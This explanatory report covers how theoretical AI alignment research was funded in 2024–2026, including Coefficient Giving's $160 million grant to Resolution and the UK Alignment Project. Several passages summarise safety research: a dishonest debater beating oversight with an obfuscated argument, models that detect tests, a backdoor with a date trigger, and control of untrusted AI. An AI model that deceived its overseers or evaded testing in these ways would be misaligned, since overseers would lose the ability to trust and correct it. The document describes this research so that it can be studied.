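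Experiments give faster feedback than theory. Open Philanthropy complained that progress on agency had been very hard to make and disconnected from real AI systems. Some people who fund or run theoretical programmes agree, including Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), a group that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In a discussion beneath *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), Ammann wrote that theory by itself gives researchers a poor basis for deciding what to work on next, or for judging whether they are making progress at all. Ammann had seen many intriguing ideas come to nothing because nobody had turned them into claims about real systems.

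Adam Scholl replied that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon would hardly have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, suspected that Carnot and Shannon had gained something from the industrial advances around them. Carnot's case supports both of them. He published his theory of heat engines in 1824, more than a century after the first practical steam engine, so he had working machines to explain, while a theorist of superintelligence has none. But other scientists mostly ignored his book for at least ten years, and a funder that wanted results within a two-year grant would have given up on him.

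Experimenters can also study the systems in question, or something close to them. Open Philanthropy thought thorough experiments were usually a more sensible way than mathematics to answer questions about today's language models. Theorists reply that today's models are only proxies for the systems that worry them, and Demski's point about intelligent agents breaking old patterns applies here. Teixeira, who favours experiments, also regards current models as proxies and thinks researchers go wrong when they forget this. Open Philanthropy accepted much of this argument. It wrote that no experiment can search every possible input, that such searches will get harder as AI improves, and that people may eventually have reason to distrust what their AI systems tell them. It disagreed with the theorists mainly about how many questions experiments already cannot answer well.

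Short timelines are a stronger reason not to fund theory. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce anything usable. It still saw several ways theory could be useful. AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, or society might choose to slow it down. If neither happened, AI assistants might automate the research, and theory done now could give them a starting point. Theorists often add that people will not be able to trust an AI system's solution to alignment unless they understand the problem much better than they do now.

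That last argument gets stronger as AI improves, but only if theorists can make enough progress beforehand. By 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking expected transformative AI sooner than before, and the funder had a team planning for it to arrive within a few years.

Theory is also hard to judge, which had troubled Open Philanthropy since its review of MIRI. In 2023 Cotra advertised for a specialist in a subfield such as alignment theory. In 2025 Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might lack the expertise to separate useful proposals about agency from useless ones, and that its whole list of research areas favoured subjects its grant evaluators already knew. Theorists usually reply that funders should let people who know the subject choose. A funder that does this still has to decide whom to trust, and theorists who assess one another's work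 may be too generous. PIBBSS's fellowship lead conceded that the organisation was not very good at publishing how it selected people and research, and also wanted critics from outside AI safety.

### How smaller funders choose

SFF hires its assessors temporarily. One of them described the job in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 appeal for people to join Coefficient Giving. Assessors spend a month or two reviewing applicants and then allocate millions of dollars, largely on the common-sense judgement that a group seems good and short of money. The assessor asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same. The appeal's author replied that grantmakers with more time and private information might have decided some of SFF's cases differently. The author added that Coefficient Giving now spent much of its time identifying missing organisations and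 recruiting founders for them, whereas SFF mostly responds to whoever applies.

SFF's approach gives unusual research a better chance, since one enthusiastic assessor can be enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million for a round that was supposed to distribute between $10 million and $20 million. Some of this was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only as other donors give. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a higher score, because SFF wants recipients to have more than one source of income. However, a group of obscure theorists with a one-to-one pledge of $100,000 receives none of it until another donor gives.

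The Long-Term Future Fund relies on a small committee. Its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), names four permanent managers and five guests. It also lists a $72,000 grant for a retreat for winners of ARC's contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. This appears to be the grant that donation trackers list as the fund's gift to ARC. If so, the money paid for an event and not for ARC's own researchers.

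The Long-Term Future Fund justified some of its grants more by the person than by the idea. For example, it gave $40,680 towards a student's master's degree at Stanford, with perfect grades and previous alignment research among its reasons. Judging applicants this way makes small grants easier to decide, but favours people with conventional credentials. The fund was also not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund until 2023, had handled Open Philanthropy's smaller technical grants after three of its grantmakers left in 2021, and had then moved to its work on bringing people into the field.

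Manifund gives budgets to individual regrantors, much as the Future Fund did, and publishes their reasons for making grants. Regrantors do not necessarily prefer theory. Four of them gave a total of $115,000 to Apart Research, which introduces newcomers to AI safety. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of that and praised Apart's culture of hands-on experiments.

Grants to small theory groups were usually this size or smaller. Orthogonal, a small agent foundations group, received $55,000 in 2023, and AFFINE's two awards in 2025 totaled less than $250,000. Such small grants are awkward for a large funder. According to the 2026 appeal for grantmakers, each new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Moving $30 million in grants of $55,000 would take about 545 decisions, or more than two every working day.

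### Why one grantmaker paid for PIBBSS

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, gave PIBBSS $25,000 as a Manifund regrantor in 2024 and published his reasoning. He thought some of its "blue sky" research was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if AI improved itself very suddenly, if AI systems could not safely help with alignment, or if people had more time than he expected.

Kidd thought MATS's own mix of basic and applied research was a better strategy for the field. He still funded PIBBSS, because companies and MATS already supported so much applied work that an extra dollar might do more good elsewhere. A donor's judgement about such gaps in funding can justify a grant to research that the donor would not put first.

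He also valued the people PIBBSS trained. One of MATS's categories of researcher is the "connector", who links exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes starts a new line of research. Kidd thought that connectors needed one or two years to develop, far longer than MATS's ten-week programme, and that few employers wanted them. As evidence that PIBBSS could find such people, he cited Adam Shai, who had brought ideas from computational mechanics to the study of AI models, and Martín Soto, who had worked on decision theory.

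Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might be moving towards mainstream interpretability. He thought the move might bring in more money but would be a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". Ammann said the reason for the change was instead that PIBBSS's first two years had produced disappointing research and its leaders wanted more contact between theory and practice. Teixeira denied that PIBBSS was abandoning its original purpose. He preferred quick experiments himself, but thought MIRI's retreat from research gave PIBBSS more reason to host other kinds of work. A mentor from interpretability suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of participants should do empirical work, which would still leave theorists in a large majority.

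Kidd admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to experts, whom he hoped to find at PIBBSS itself. He had not examined its selection process and urged it to publish one. He could not judge the theory much better than Open Philanthropy could, but he risked far less by being wrong. He chose $25,000 because PIBBSS needed at least that much for its appeal to go ahead, which gave other donors time to consider it. He thought the sum made little difference to a group with a large budget, but still saw some point in it because large funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability.

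### Less money, a smaller share or too few applicants?

Funding for agent foundations did fall. In 2024, all of MIRI's donors together gave far less than Open Philanthropy alone had given in 2020. But MIRI was not fundraising in 2024 and was closing its agent foundations team, so the fall was due to its own decisions as well as those of donors. ARC's income was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2022, although it included money for evaluations for part of that time. The public figures therefore don't show that donors generally withdrew from theory.

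Theory's share of the total could have shrunk even if no group lost funding. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. If a theory group had received $1 million in both years, its share would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent. Measuring the real change would require a reliable yearly total for theory across all funders, which is difficult to compile. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) was meant to show funders what had already received money, and how much, but reports that this was hard to do.

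Open Philanthropy also blamed a shortage of good proposals. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a second technical grantmaking team there before the 2025 call, said that its staff had looked for opportunities they were missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. But he also said that the funder had too few grantmakers, and Cotra had estimated in 2023 that more staff could at least double its technical grants. Some good proposals may have waited because so few people were reading them.

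The funder may have partly caused the shortage of theory applicants. Its call for proposals said that jailbreaks were a favourite and that agency faced a high bar, so a researcher who could work on either would sensibly apply to work on jailbreaks. Some people in the field say they know researchers who would rather do theory but took other work because it had the jobs. The small number of strong proposals is therefore weak evidence that few people could have written one.

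Coefficient Giving has since looked for such people. In 2026, besides its $160 million grant to Resolution, it approved an initial $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision twelve days after the first conversation.

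## What did the $160 million grant to Resolution change in 2026?

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had launched the month before. That was almost as much as the funder had committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together in 2024. The grant gave theoretical alignment research its first large organisation, funded by a single donor. Several of MIRI's former theorists soon joined it.

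### From Sequent to Resolution

Most of Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute or Timaeus, a small nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau worked at the institute, where Irving was chief scientist and the alignment team ran the Alignment Project. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and two colleagues came from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. This branch of statistics uses geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on it.

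Resolution launched as Sequent in June. Two weeks later, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the organization was changing its name because a friend's startup had begun using "Sequent" about a month before it did. "Resolution" is also the name of a standard method for generating proofs in logic.

Resolution's founders initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within a couple of years, according to Clark in *Import AI 461*. They soon sped up this plan, and an advertisement for operations staff referred to having more than 60 people within six months. ARC, by comparison, has five full-time researchers.

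The founders argued that no theory nonprofit had yet changed how companies train their largest models, and that small groups were unlikely to do so in the two or three years that might remain. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months, they will do so only four to six times in that period. Resolution therefore puts several research areas in one organization. Each area has a director who has wide control over hiring and research and reports to Irving.

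### What its researchers study

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving listed six initial areas: scalable oversight, complexity theory, learning theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. He expects some to fail but thinks one or two successes could justify Resolution as a whole.

Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak supervision causes problems even in Go, where a program that trains only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than either, in the hope that the honest side will find it easier to win.

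Experiments with people exposed a weakness in this idea. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who asked pairs of people to debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest side to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she could not stop. A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest debater would reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that the same problem could affect any form of scalable oversight.

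Theory can go further than experiments here. According to Irving, today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so researchers can learn little from testing them about a superintelligent debater who could keep going for hundreds. A theorist can assume that such a debater exists, with specified strengths and limits, and try to prove whether a given set of debate rules would still favour the truth. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, provides the tools for this. Resolution's researchers hope to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that some training methods become acceptably safe as training time and data increase. They do not expect to prove this for real neural networks, and they plan to use experiments to see how far the assumptions hold.

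Learning theory addresses the risk that training never reaches a debate's safe outcome, even if one exists in principle. The founders hope that singular learning theory will show when in training developers can most easily change a model's behaviour, while scalable oversight shows what to change it to. Researchers who work on personas study why certain traits occur together in a model. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to praise dictators. Irving wants a simple mathematical model that reproduces such effects, so that theorists can work out which training methods preserve good traits as a system becomes more capable.

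Resolution gained a full agent foundations team of five people. Jeremy Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni will continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team. Demski and Garrabrant had left MIRI two years earlier and now had an institutional home again. The team's first projects build on Eisenstat's theory of condensation and Demski's work on trust between a system and its successor. The team is also looking for better foundations for game theory.

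Irving wants Resolution to value proofs that a method fails as highly as proofs that one works. He points out that some of the most famous results in complexity theory explain why whole families of techniques cannot settle the P versus NP problem. A proof that alignment is hard could also give governments a reason to slow AI development, which Irving thinks they should already be doing. The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so they could publicise such results freely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also saw this independence as an advantage.

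### The terms of the grant

The grant has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

When Resolution announced the grant, it did not say how long the money was meant to last or how it would be split between staff and computing, so the yearly amount can only be estimated. The table compares the yearly amount over different periods with the $7.66 million that MIRI spent in 2025.

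| If the money lasts | Base only, per year | Multiple of MIRI's spending | Whole grant, per year | Multiple of MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $54 million | 7.0 | $80 million | 10.4 |
| Three years | $36 million | 4.7 | $53 million | 7.0 |
| Five years | $22 million | 2.8 | $32 million | 4.2 |

Even the lowest estimate is nearly three times MIRI's budget, and little of that budget now pays for theory. ARC's own work cost roughly $3.3 million in 2024, so the base alone would have paid for more than thirty years of it.

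Salaries would leave a lot of this money for computing. Resolution says it pays well above usual nonprofit and university salaries, and it advertised an operations job at $198,000. If each of 60 employees cost $300,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, the total would be $18 million a year, or half of the annual budget if the base has to last three years. The rest could pay for offices, security, commercial AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution does not plan any large training runs.

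Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. The process was very different from its 2016 review of MIRI, which led to a grant of $500,000. The funder has since decided to move faster across all its AI work. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it, and Coefficient Giving says it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. Irving's record probably made the quick decision on Resolution easier, since he had led research teams at two AI companies and advised a government.

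### How much of the theory can AI do?

Theoretical research used to require little funding beyond salaries. Resolution asked for much more because its founders think AI can now do a large part of the work, so a group with more computing power will make faster progress. AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had impressed them a few months before their launch.

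Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work. AI systems are best at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing formal proofs. An experiment may run perfectly and still have no bearing on superintelligence. He imagines people proposing definitions and models of the problem, while AI systems suggest conjectures, look for proofs and counterexamples, and run numerical tests. The mathematics may also be fairly shallow, because so few people have tried to find the right definitions. If so, he thinks six months or a year could be enough for real progress on some questions.

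In October 2026 AI settled two questions in one of Resolution's own fields. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The simplest good method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and theorists had long assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They had also assumed that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network (APSP). Many other results about the difficulty of problems depended on these two assumptions. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions, reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

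The practical gain is tiny, since the new exponent by itself would save less than 2 per cent of the work for a list of a billion numbers. But experts had tried for decades to find any such improvement, and most had come to believe none existed. This result makes it hard to argue that AI cannot do original work in complexity theory.

The 3SUM question, however, had an exact statement, and everyone knew what would count as an answer. Theoretical alignment research has few questions like that. Most of the difficulty is in finding a definition of trust, agency or honest debate that is precise enough to reason about and still captures what matters. Irving's founding team wrote at the launch that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI does not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

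Baig, Joren and Benton tested part of this judgement in *TASTE* (2026). They gave AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time. People would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. If each pair counted once, guessing would score 60 per cent or more about one time in 25, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored close to chance and one below it.

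*TASTE* is a small test, and its proposals cover AI safety in general. People also disagree with its labels nearly a quarter of the time, so some of the model's "mistakes" may be reasonable opinions. Still, newer models are much better at mathematics but show no sign of improvement on *TASTE*. This could be because AI has become excellent at answering precise questions but is still poor at choosing among vague ones.

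Resolution's theorists disagree about how much this limits them. Gillen is unsure how much AI will speed up the agent foundations team but thinks it is worth trying. Demski, who will work on the same team, already finds recent models very helpful. If AFFINE's organisers are right that the field will need people mainly to choose the questions, a group that buys computing without finding such people will mostly produce proofs that nobody needs. Making $52 million depend on both hiring and computing needs is a sensible precaution against this. Irving also expects strong diminishing returns from spending more on computing in any one area, which is one of his reasons for funding several.

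Access to the best models may matter as much as money. Nobody outside Anthropic could have bought time on the internal model that produced the 3SUM proof. Resolution's founders expect companies to keep some of their strongest models private for long periods and to share them only with outsiders who have good security. That security would be very expensive for a five-person group, but a larger organisation can spread the cost over many projects, and it would keep this advantage even if ordinary computing became cheap.

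Before joining Resolution, Gillen worried that research on automating alignment might improve AI's general abilities and leave less time to solve alignment, though his best guess is that Resolution will avoid such work. He thinks delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical research, including his own.

Irving and his former colleagues discuss a further difficulty in the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Suppose that developers fail to make a new model capable 20 per cent of the time, and fail to align it equally often. If the model is weak, they notice and fix it. If it is misaligned and superintelligent, they may never get the chance. Trial and error therefore works better for making AI more capable than for aligning it, and automating both equally would favour capabilities. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes theory can reveal some of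 these mistakes beforehand, but he does not strongly expect it to do so in time.

### Who else gained

Coefficient Giving's other grantmaking grew just as quickly. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has highlighted four recipients.

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment theory, with related experiments |
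| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Mainly experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI under control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and analysis on AI progress |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, Resolution's grant will be 16 per cent of the total. In 2024, all alignment and oversight research together received about 7 per cent. Theory's share has therefore probably risen, even after allowing for Resolution's spending on experiments, but Resolution alone accounts for nearly all of the known increase.

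Other theory groups are growing too. ARC plans to expand, though it has not named a donor for this. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, has opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its leaders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, along with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to help start it. They want to do for AI what modern cryptography did for secret codes. Designers used to wait for someone to break a code and then patch it. Cryptographers later defined security exactly and built systems that provably met the definition, given certain mathematical assumptions. RESI also plans to use AI at every stage of its research.

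The smallest groups have gained much less. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time creating new organisations. The closure favours people whom grantmakers already know.

Resolution's budget for outside grants could help here. Its staff can judge theoretical work far better than most funders, who have struggled to do so since the first grants to MIRI. But applicants would be asking for money from a group that competes with them for staff and attention, and the budget is small.

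### Does Resolution take researchers from smaller groups?

Resolution has already drawn senior people away from other alignment groups. Timaeus lost its head of research and several other senior people, the British government lost the leaders of its alignment team, and MIRI appears to have lost Eisenstat. Resolution's founders acknowledged at the launch that the field was short of experienced researchers who could help start organisations, and that they might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people.

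The losses are less serious when a researcher leaves a small group that was barely surviving than when one leaves a stable team. By joining Resolution, Demski could stop applying for grants and work every day with people who had been scattered since 2024. But if two of ARC's five researchers left for higher pay, ARC would lose 40 per cent of its research staff, and Resolution's would barely grow.

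Whether the field gains overall depends on how many people Resolution attracts from outside the field. Irving hopes to hire strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who have never worked on alignment. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, Holness-Tofts is mentoring people who want to start headhunting projects and is interested in very large prizes that would give researchers some of the financial upside of a startup.

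Resolution does not generally plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders admitted that this could reduce opportunities for them. If experienced theorists leave the groups that train newcomers, fewer people will be ready to replace them in a few years. The agent foundations team is a partial exception, since it intends to take interns and junior researchers after hiring more senior ones.

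### More money is not the same as more donors

Resolution says that Coefficient Giving will be its "sole funder to start", so its effective number of funders is 1. Coefficient Giving once preferred to pay for no more than half of any organisation's budget. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources after it has shown that partly automated research works.

A large gift can make a field richer and more dependent at the same time. Suppose two donors each give $2 million a year to theory, so the effective number of funders is 2. If one of them adds $50 million, the field has more than thirteen times as much money, but the effective number of funders falls to about 1.08.

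Other organisations have raised sums that are large for the field from several donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes one case, a nonprofit that does mostly experimental safety research. But many groups find this difficult. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists the search for other funders as one reason good organisations remain short of money, because "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other donors, some with billions to give. These donors help protect the field if one person has a change of heart or loses a fortune, but they give much less protection against a mistake by their shared advisers.

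The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new donor with its own staff. By mid-2026 it had announced about $130 million in AI safety grants, and the safety of AI models is one of its priorities. But according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it had only two people working on these grants and accepted no general applications, so an unknown theory group had no obvious way to ask for money.

Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. If 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving is unsure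 how much will arrive or when, but it is helping its grantees expand now, partly so that they will be ready to use the money.

Hundreds of newly rich donors would make theory less dependent on Good Ventures, especially if some of them understood the research well enough to choose what to fund themselves. But their fortunes would rise and fall together, as those of MIRI's cryptocurrency donors did, so a fall in AI share prices could reduce many donors' giving in the same month. Stan makes a similar point about groups that investigate AI companies, whose future funding increasingly depends on the value of those companies.

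## Do governments and universities sustain this research?

Governments and universities pay for a good deal of theoretical alignment research, but it is too early to say that they sustain it. Nearly all the public money has come through programmes with an end date. Most of it has gone to long-established academic subjects, such as game theory and statistics, and very little to agent foundations.

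### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million to give away, partly to recruit theorists from outside the field. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post on a forum for the proof-checking language Lean, Irving (2025) wrote that AISI wanted more experts in complexity theory and other branches of theory to work on safety, including people who had never done so.

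Applicants had six weeks to submit an outline. AISI then paired each shortlisted team with a researcher for four weeks to improve the full proposal. AISI promised in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* to make decisions by about mid-November, but it did not announce the awards until February 2026, almost seven months after the launch. Coefficient Giving later took six weeks to approve a grant to Resolution that was more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project fund.

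The fund attracted far more applications than it could support. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applicants. In November 2025, while the reviews were under way, Irving (2025) appealed on the social network Bluesky for another £13 million to £17 million because about 100 of the applications looked "very promising". By February, AISI had found another £12 million, which brought the fund to £27 million (about $36 million). The average award was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more, though the reviewers probably rejected some of them on merit.

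The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could judge theory better than most funders because its own alignment team did similar research. Its outside advisers included the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who now helps lead RESI, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University. In a statement published by AISI, Lincoln argued that provable guarantees suit a problem whose solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A safety method that usually works may fail against an AI system that searches for exceptions, but a proof rules out exceptions as long as its assumptions hold. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. The field is so small that the people best able to judge proposals often have ties to the applicants.

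### What the fund paid for

AISI and the winning institutions have described eleven of the projects in some detail.

| Project | Host | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | Mathematical theory |
| Mechanism and information design for AI | Yale and MIT | Economic theory |
| Designing human–AI interactions | Toulouse and Northwestern | Economic theory |
| Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Toronto | Game theory |
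| What data reveal honest human preferences | Stanford | Statistics |
| Whether corrective training can be trusted | Alberta | Statistics |
| Estimating rare failures of language models | Alberta | Statistics |
| Making the results of training more predictable | Stanford | Physics, with experiments |
| Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | Toronto | Physics, with experiments |
| Whether models can tell that they are being tested | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Experiments |
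| Scientist AI, a system designed to be safe | LawZero | Building a system |

Universities or academic institutes host ten of the eleven projects. Four projects are mainly theoretical, and five develop statistical or physical ideas that researchers can test on real models. The sample is unrepresentative because AISI chose three to show the fund's range and the others are included because their hosts publicised them. Still, theory seems to have done better than in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals.

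Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford is the most direct attempt at a theory of catastrophic misalignment. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, it will produce a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Researchers now debate this mostly through verbal arguments or experiments on particular AI systems. With an agreed mathematical model, they could investigate which features of training cause the problem and try to prove that removing one of them would prevent it.

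Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues want to apply two fields of economics, mechanism design and information design, to AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to behave in a desired way, as a well-designed auction leads bidders to reveal what they would pay. Information design is the study of what each party should be allowed to know. One useful difference between AI systems and people is that a developer can erase a system's memory and repeat the same test a thousand times, while a person would remember the first test and might behave differently in the second. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a related award to Smolin, an economist in Toulouse, and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern, for work on misalignment and trust.

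Like ARC, Bei Jiang at Alberta wants to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Jiang plans to use standard statistical tools for rare events, which language model evaluators seldom use. One common tool, importance sampling, makes dangerous cases more frequent in the tests and then corrects the estimate to account for this. If a tester makes one kind of input a thousand times more common than normal and sees failures from it in 2 per cent of tests, the real rate is about 0.002 per cent.

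Jiang's approach is likely to produce usable results sooner than ARC's, which has yet to beat sophisticated sampling on trained language models. But a tester who relies on sampling must be able to produce the dangerous input, so no statistical correction will expose a model like the one in ARC's example, whose trigger is a date that testers cannot convincingly fake.

### Whose money was it?

The Alignment Project is a government programme, but governments paid for only part of it. AISI's *The Alignment Project* names sixteen backers. Five are public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four are companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and six are philanthropic or venture funds. The sixteenth, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), receives money from both governments and private donors.

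OpenAI is the only large contributor whose share is public. The British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), gives no figures for the other backers. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the fund, and almost half of the £12 million that arrived after the launch. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helped administer the grant. OpenAI said its money gave it no influence over which projects AISI chose.

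The effective number of funders could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5, if a single backer supplied everything that OpenAI did not, to almost 12, if the other fifteen gave equal amounts. The British government probably gave a large share, which would put the figure towards the lower end. Either way, the fund was less independent of private donors than its name suggests, since two of its six philanthropic and venture backers, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, are also among the main philanthropic funders of AI safety.

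Some individual grants are easier to trace. ELLIS Institute (2026) credits the British government with a grant that pays five researchers in Tübingen, Germany, for two years to study models that behave differently when they detect a test. Canada's contribution is much smaller. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four projects that each get $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs $660,000, so the $1 million would cover only about half of the second year if every project continued.

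A year is little time for theoretical research. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is trying to establish whether corrective training can reliably make AI systems safe or whether they need more fundamental safeguards. A statistician might partly answer this question in a year for a simplified model of training, but could hardly hire a doctoral student with a one-year grant. The Alberta and Toronto researchers can accept one-year grants because their universities employ them anyway.

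### The second round

In February 2026, AISI promised that applications for a second round would open that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still gave the same date in March. By August, AISI was saying that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change, and no date or budget for the further programmes.

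Two explanations seem likely. First, AISI had awarded all of the first £27 million, so a second round of the same size needed new money from the government and its partners, and completing the first sum had taken several months and a public appeal. Second, Irving and the leaders of the alignment team, who ran the project, had left by June to found Resolution. Theorists who can spend four weeks improving someone else's proposal about computational complexity are much harder for a government department to replace than a grants officer.

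Earlier AISI schemes were also short-lived or funded other subjects. AISI's *Grants* describes two, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which paid for 20 projects on how society could withstand AI-related risks, and the Challenge Fund, which offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. A theorist funded by one AISI programme therefore can't expect the next to cover the same subject, even if AISI's total spending stays level.

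The terms can be awkward for small groups too. The Challenge Fund paid monthly in arrears, once the recipient had reported on agreed milestones. A university can pay a researcher's salary for a month and claim the money back, but a nonprofit without reserves may not be able to. Milestones are also a worse fit for a theorist who does not know whether a proof exists than for an experimenter with a list of tests to run. Most of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and ARC were for general support and had neither drawback.

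Even so, AISI's first round found 60 projects worth funding in a few months, while Open Philanthropy was still complaining of a shortage of good ones. Many of the applicants had probably never approached a donor in the effective altruism community. But if the next government programme starts two years late, some of them will have gone back to their old subjects.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

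The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research, has committed more public money to mathematics for AI safety than AISI has. Its programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million, about half the size of the grant to Resolution.

Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let a second AI system act only after proving that the action was safe enough. Such a proof requires a mathematical model of the part of the world that the second system controls, a specification of what must not happen there, and a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check.

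One type of certificate gives every possible state of a system a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in any accident state, and is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value at the next moment is never higher than its present value. By a classical theorem, the probability of ever reaching an accident is at most the starting score. If engineers found such a score for a power grid controlled by a neural network, and it started at 0.001, the probability of a blackout would be at most one in a thousand, however long the grid ran. Finding the score may be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so people can leave the search to an AI system they do not trust.

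The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid. It also differs from what MIRI and ARC were looking for. The certificate covers the neural network's behaviour in one well-described setting, so nobody needs to know what the network would do in other circumstances or whether it has goals. Critics of this approach doubt that anyone could describe the whole world in enough detail to give such a guarantee for a system that acts freely in it.

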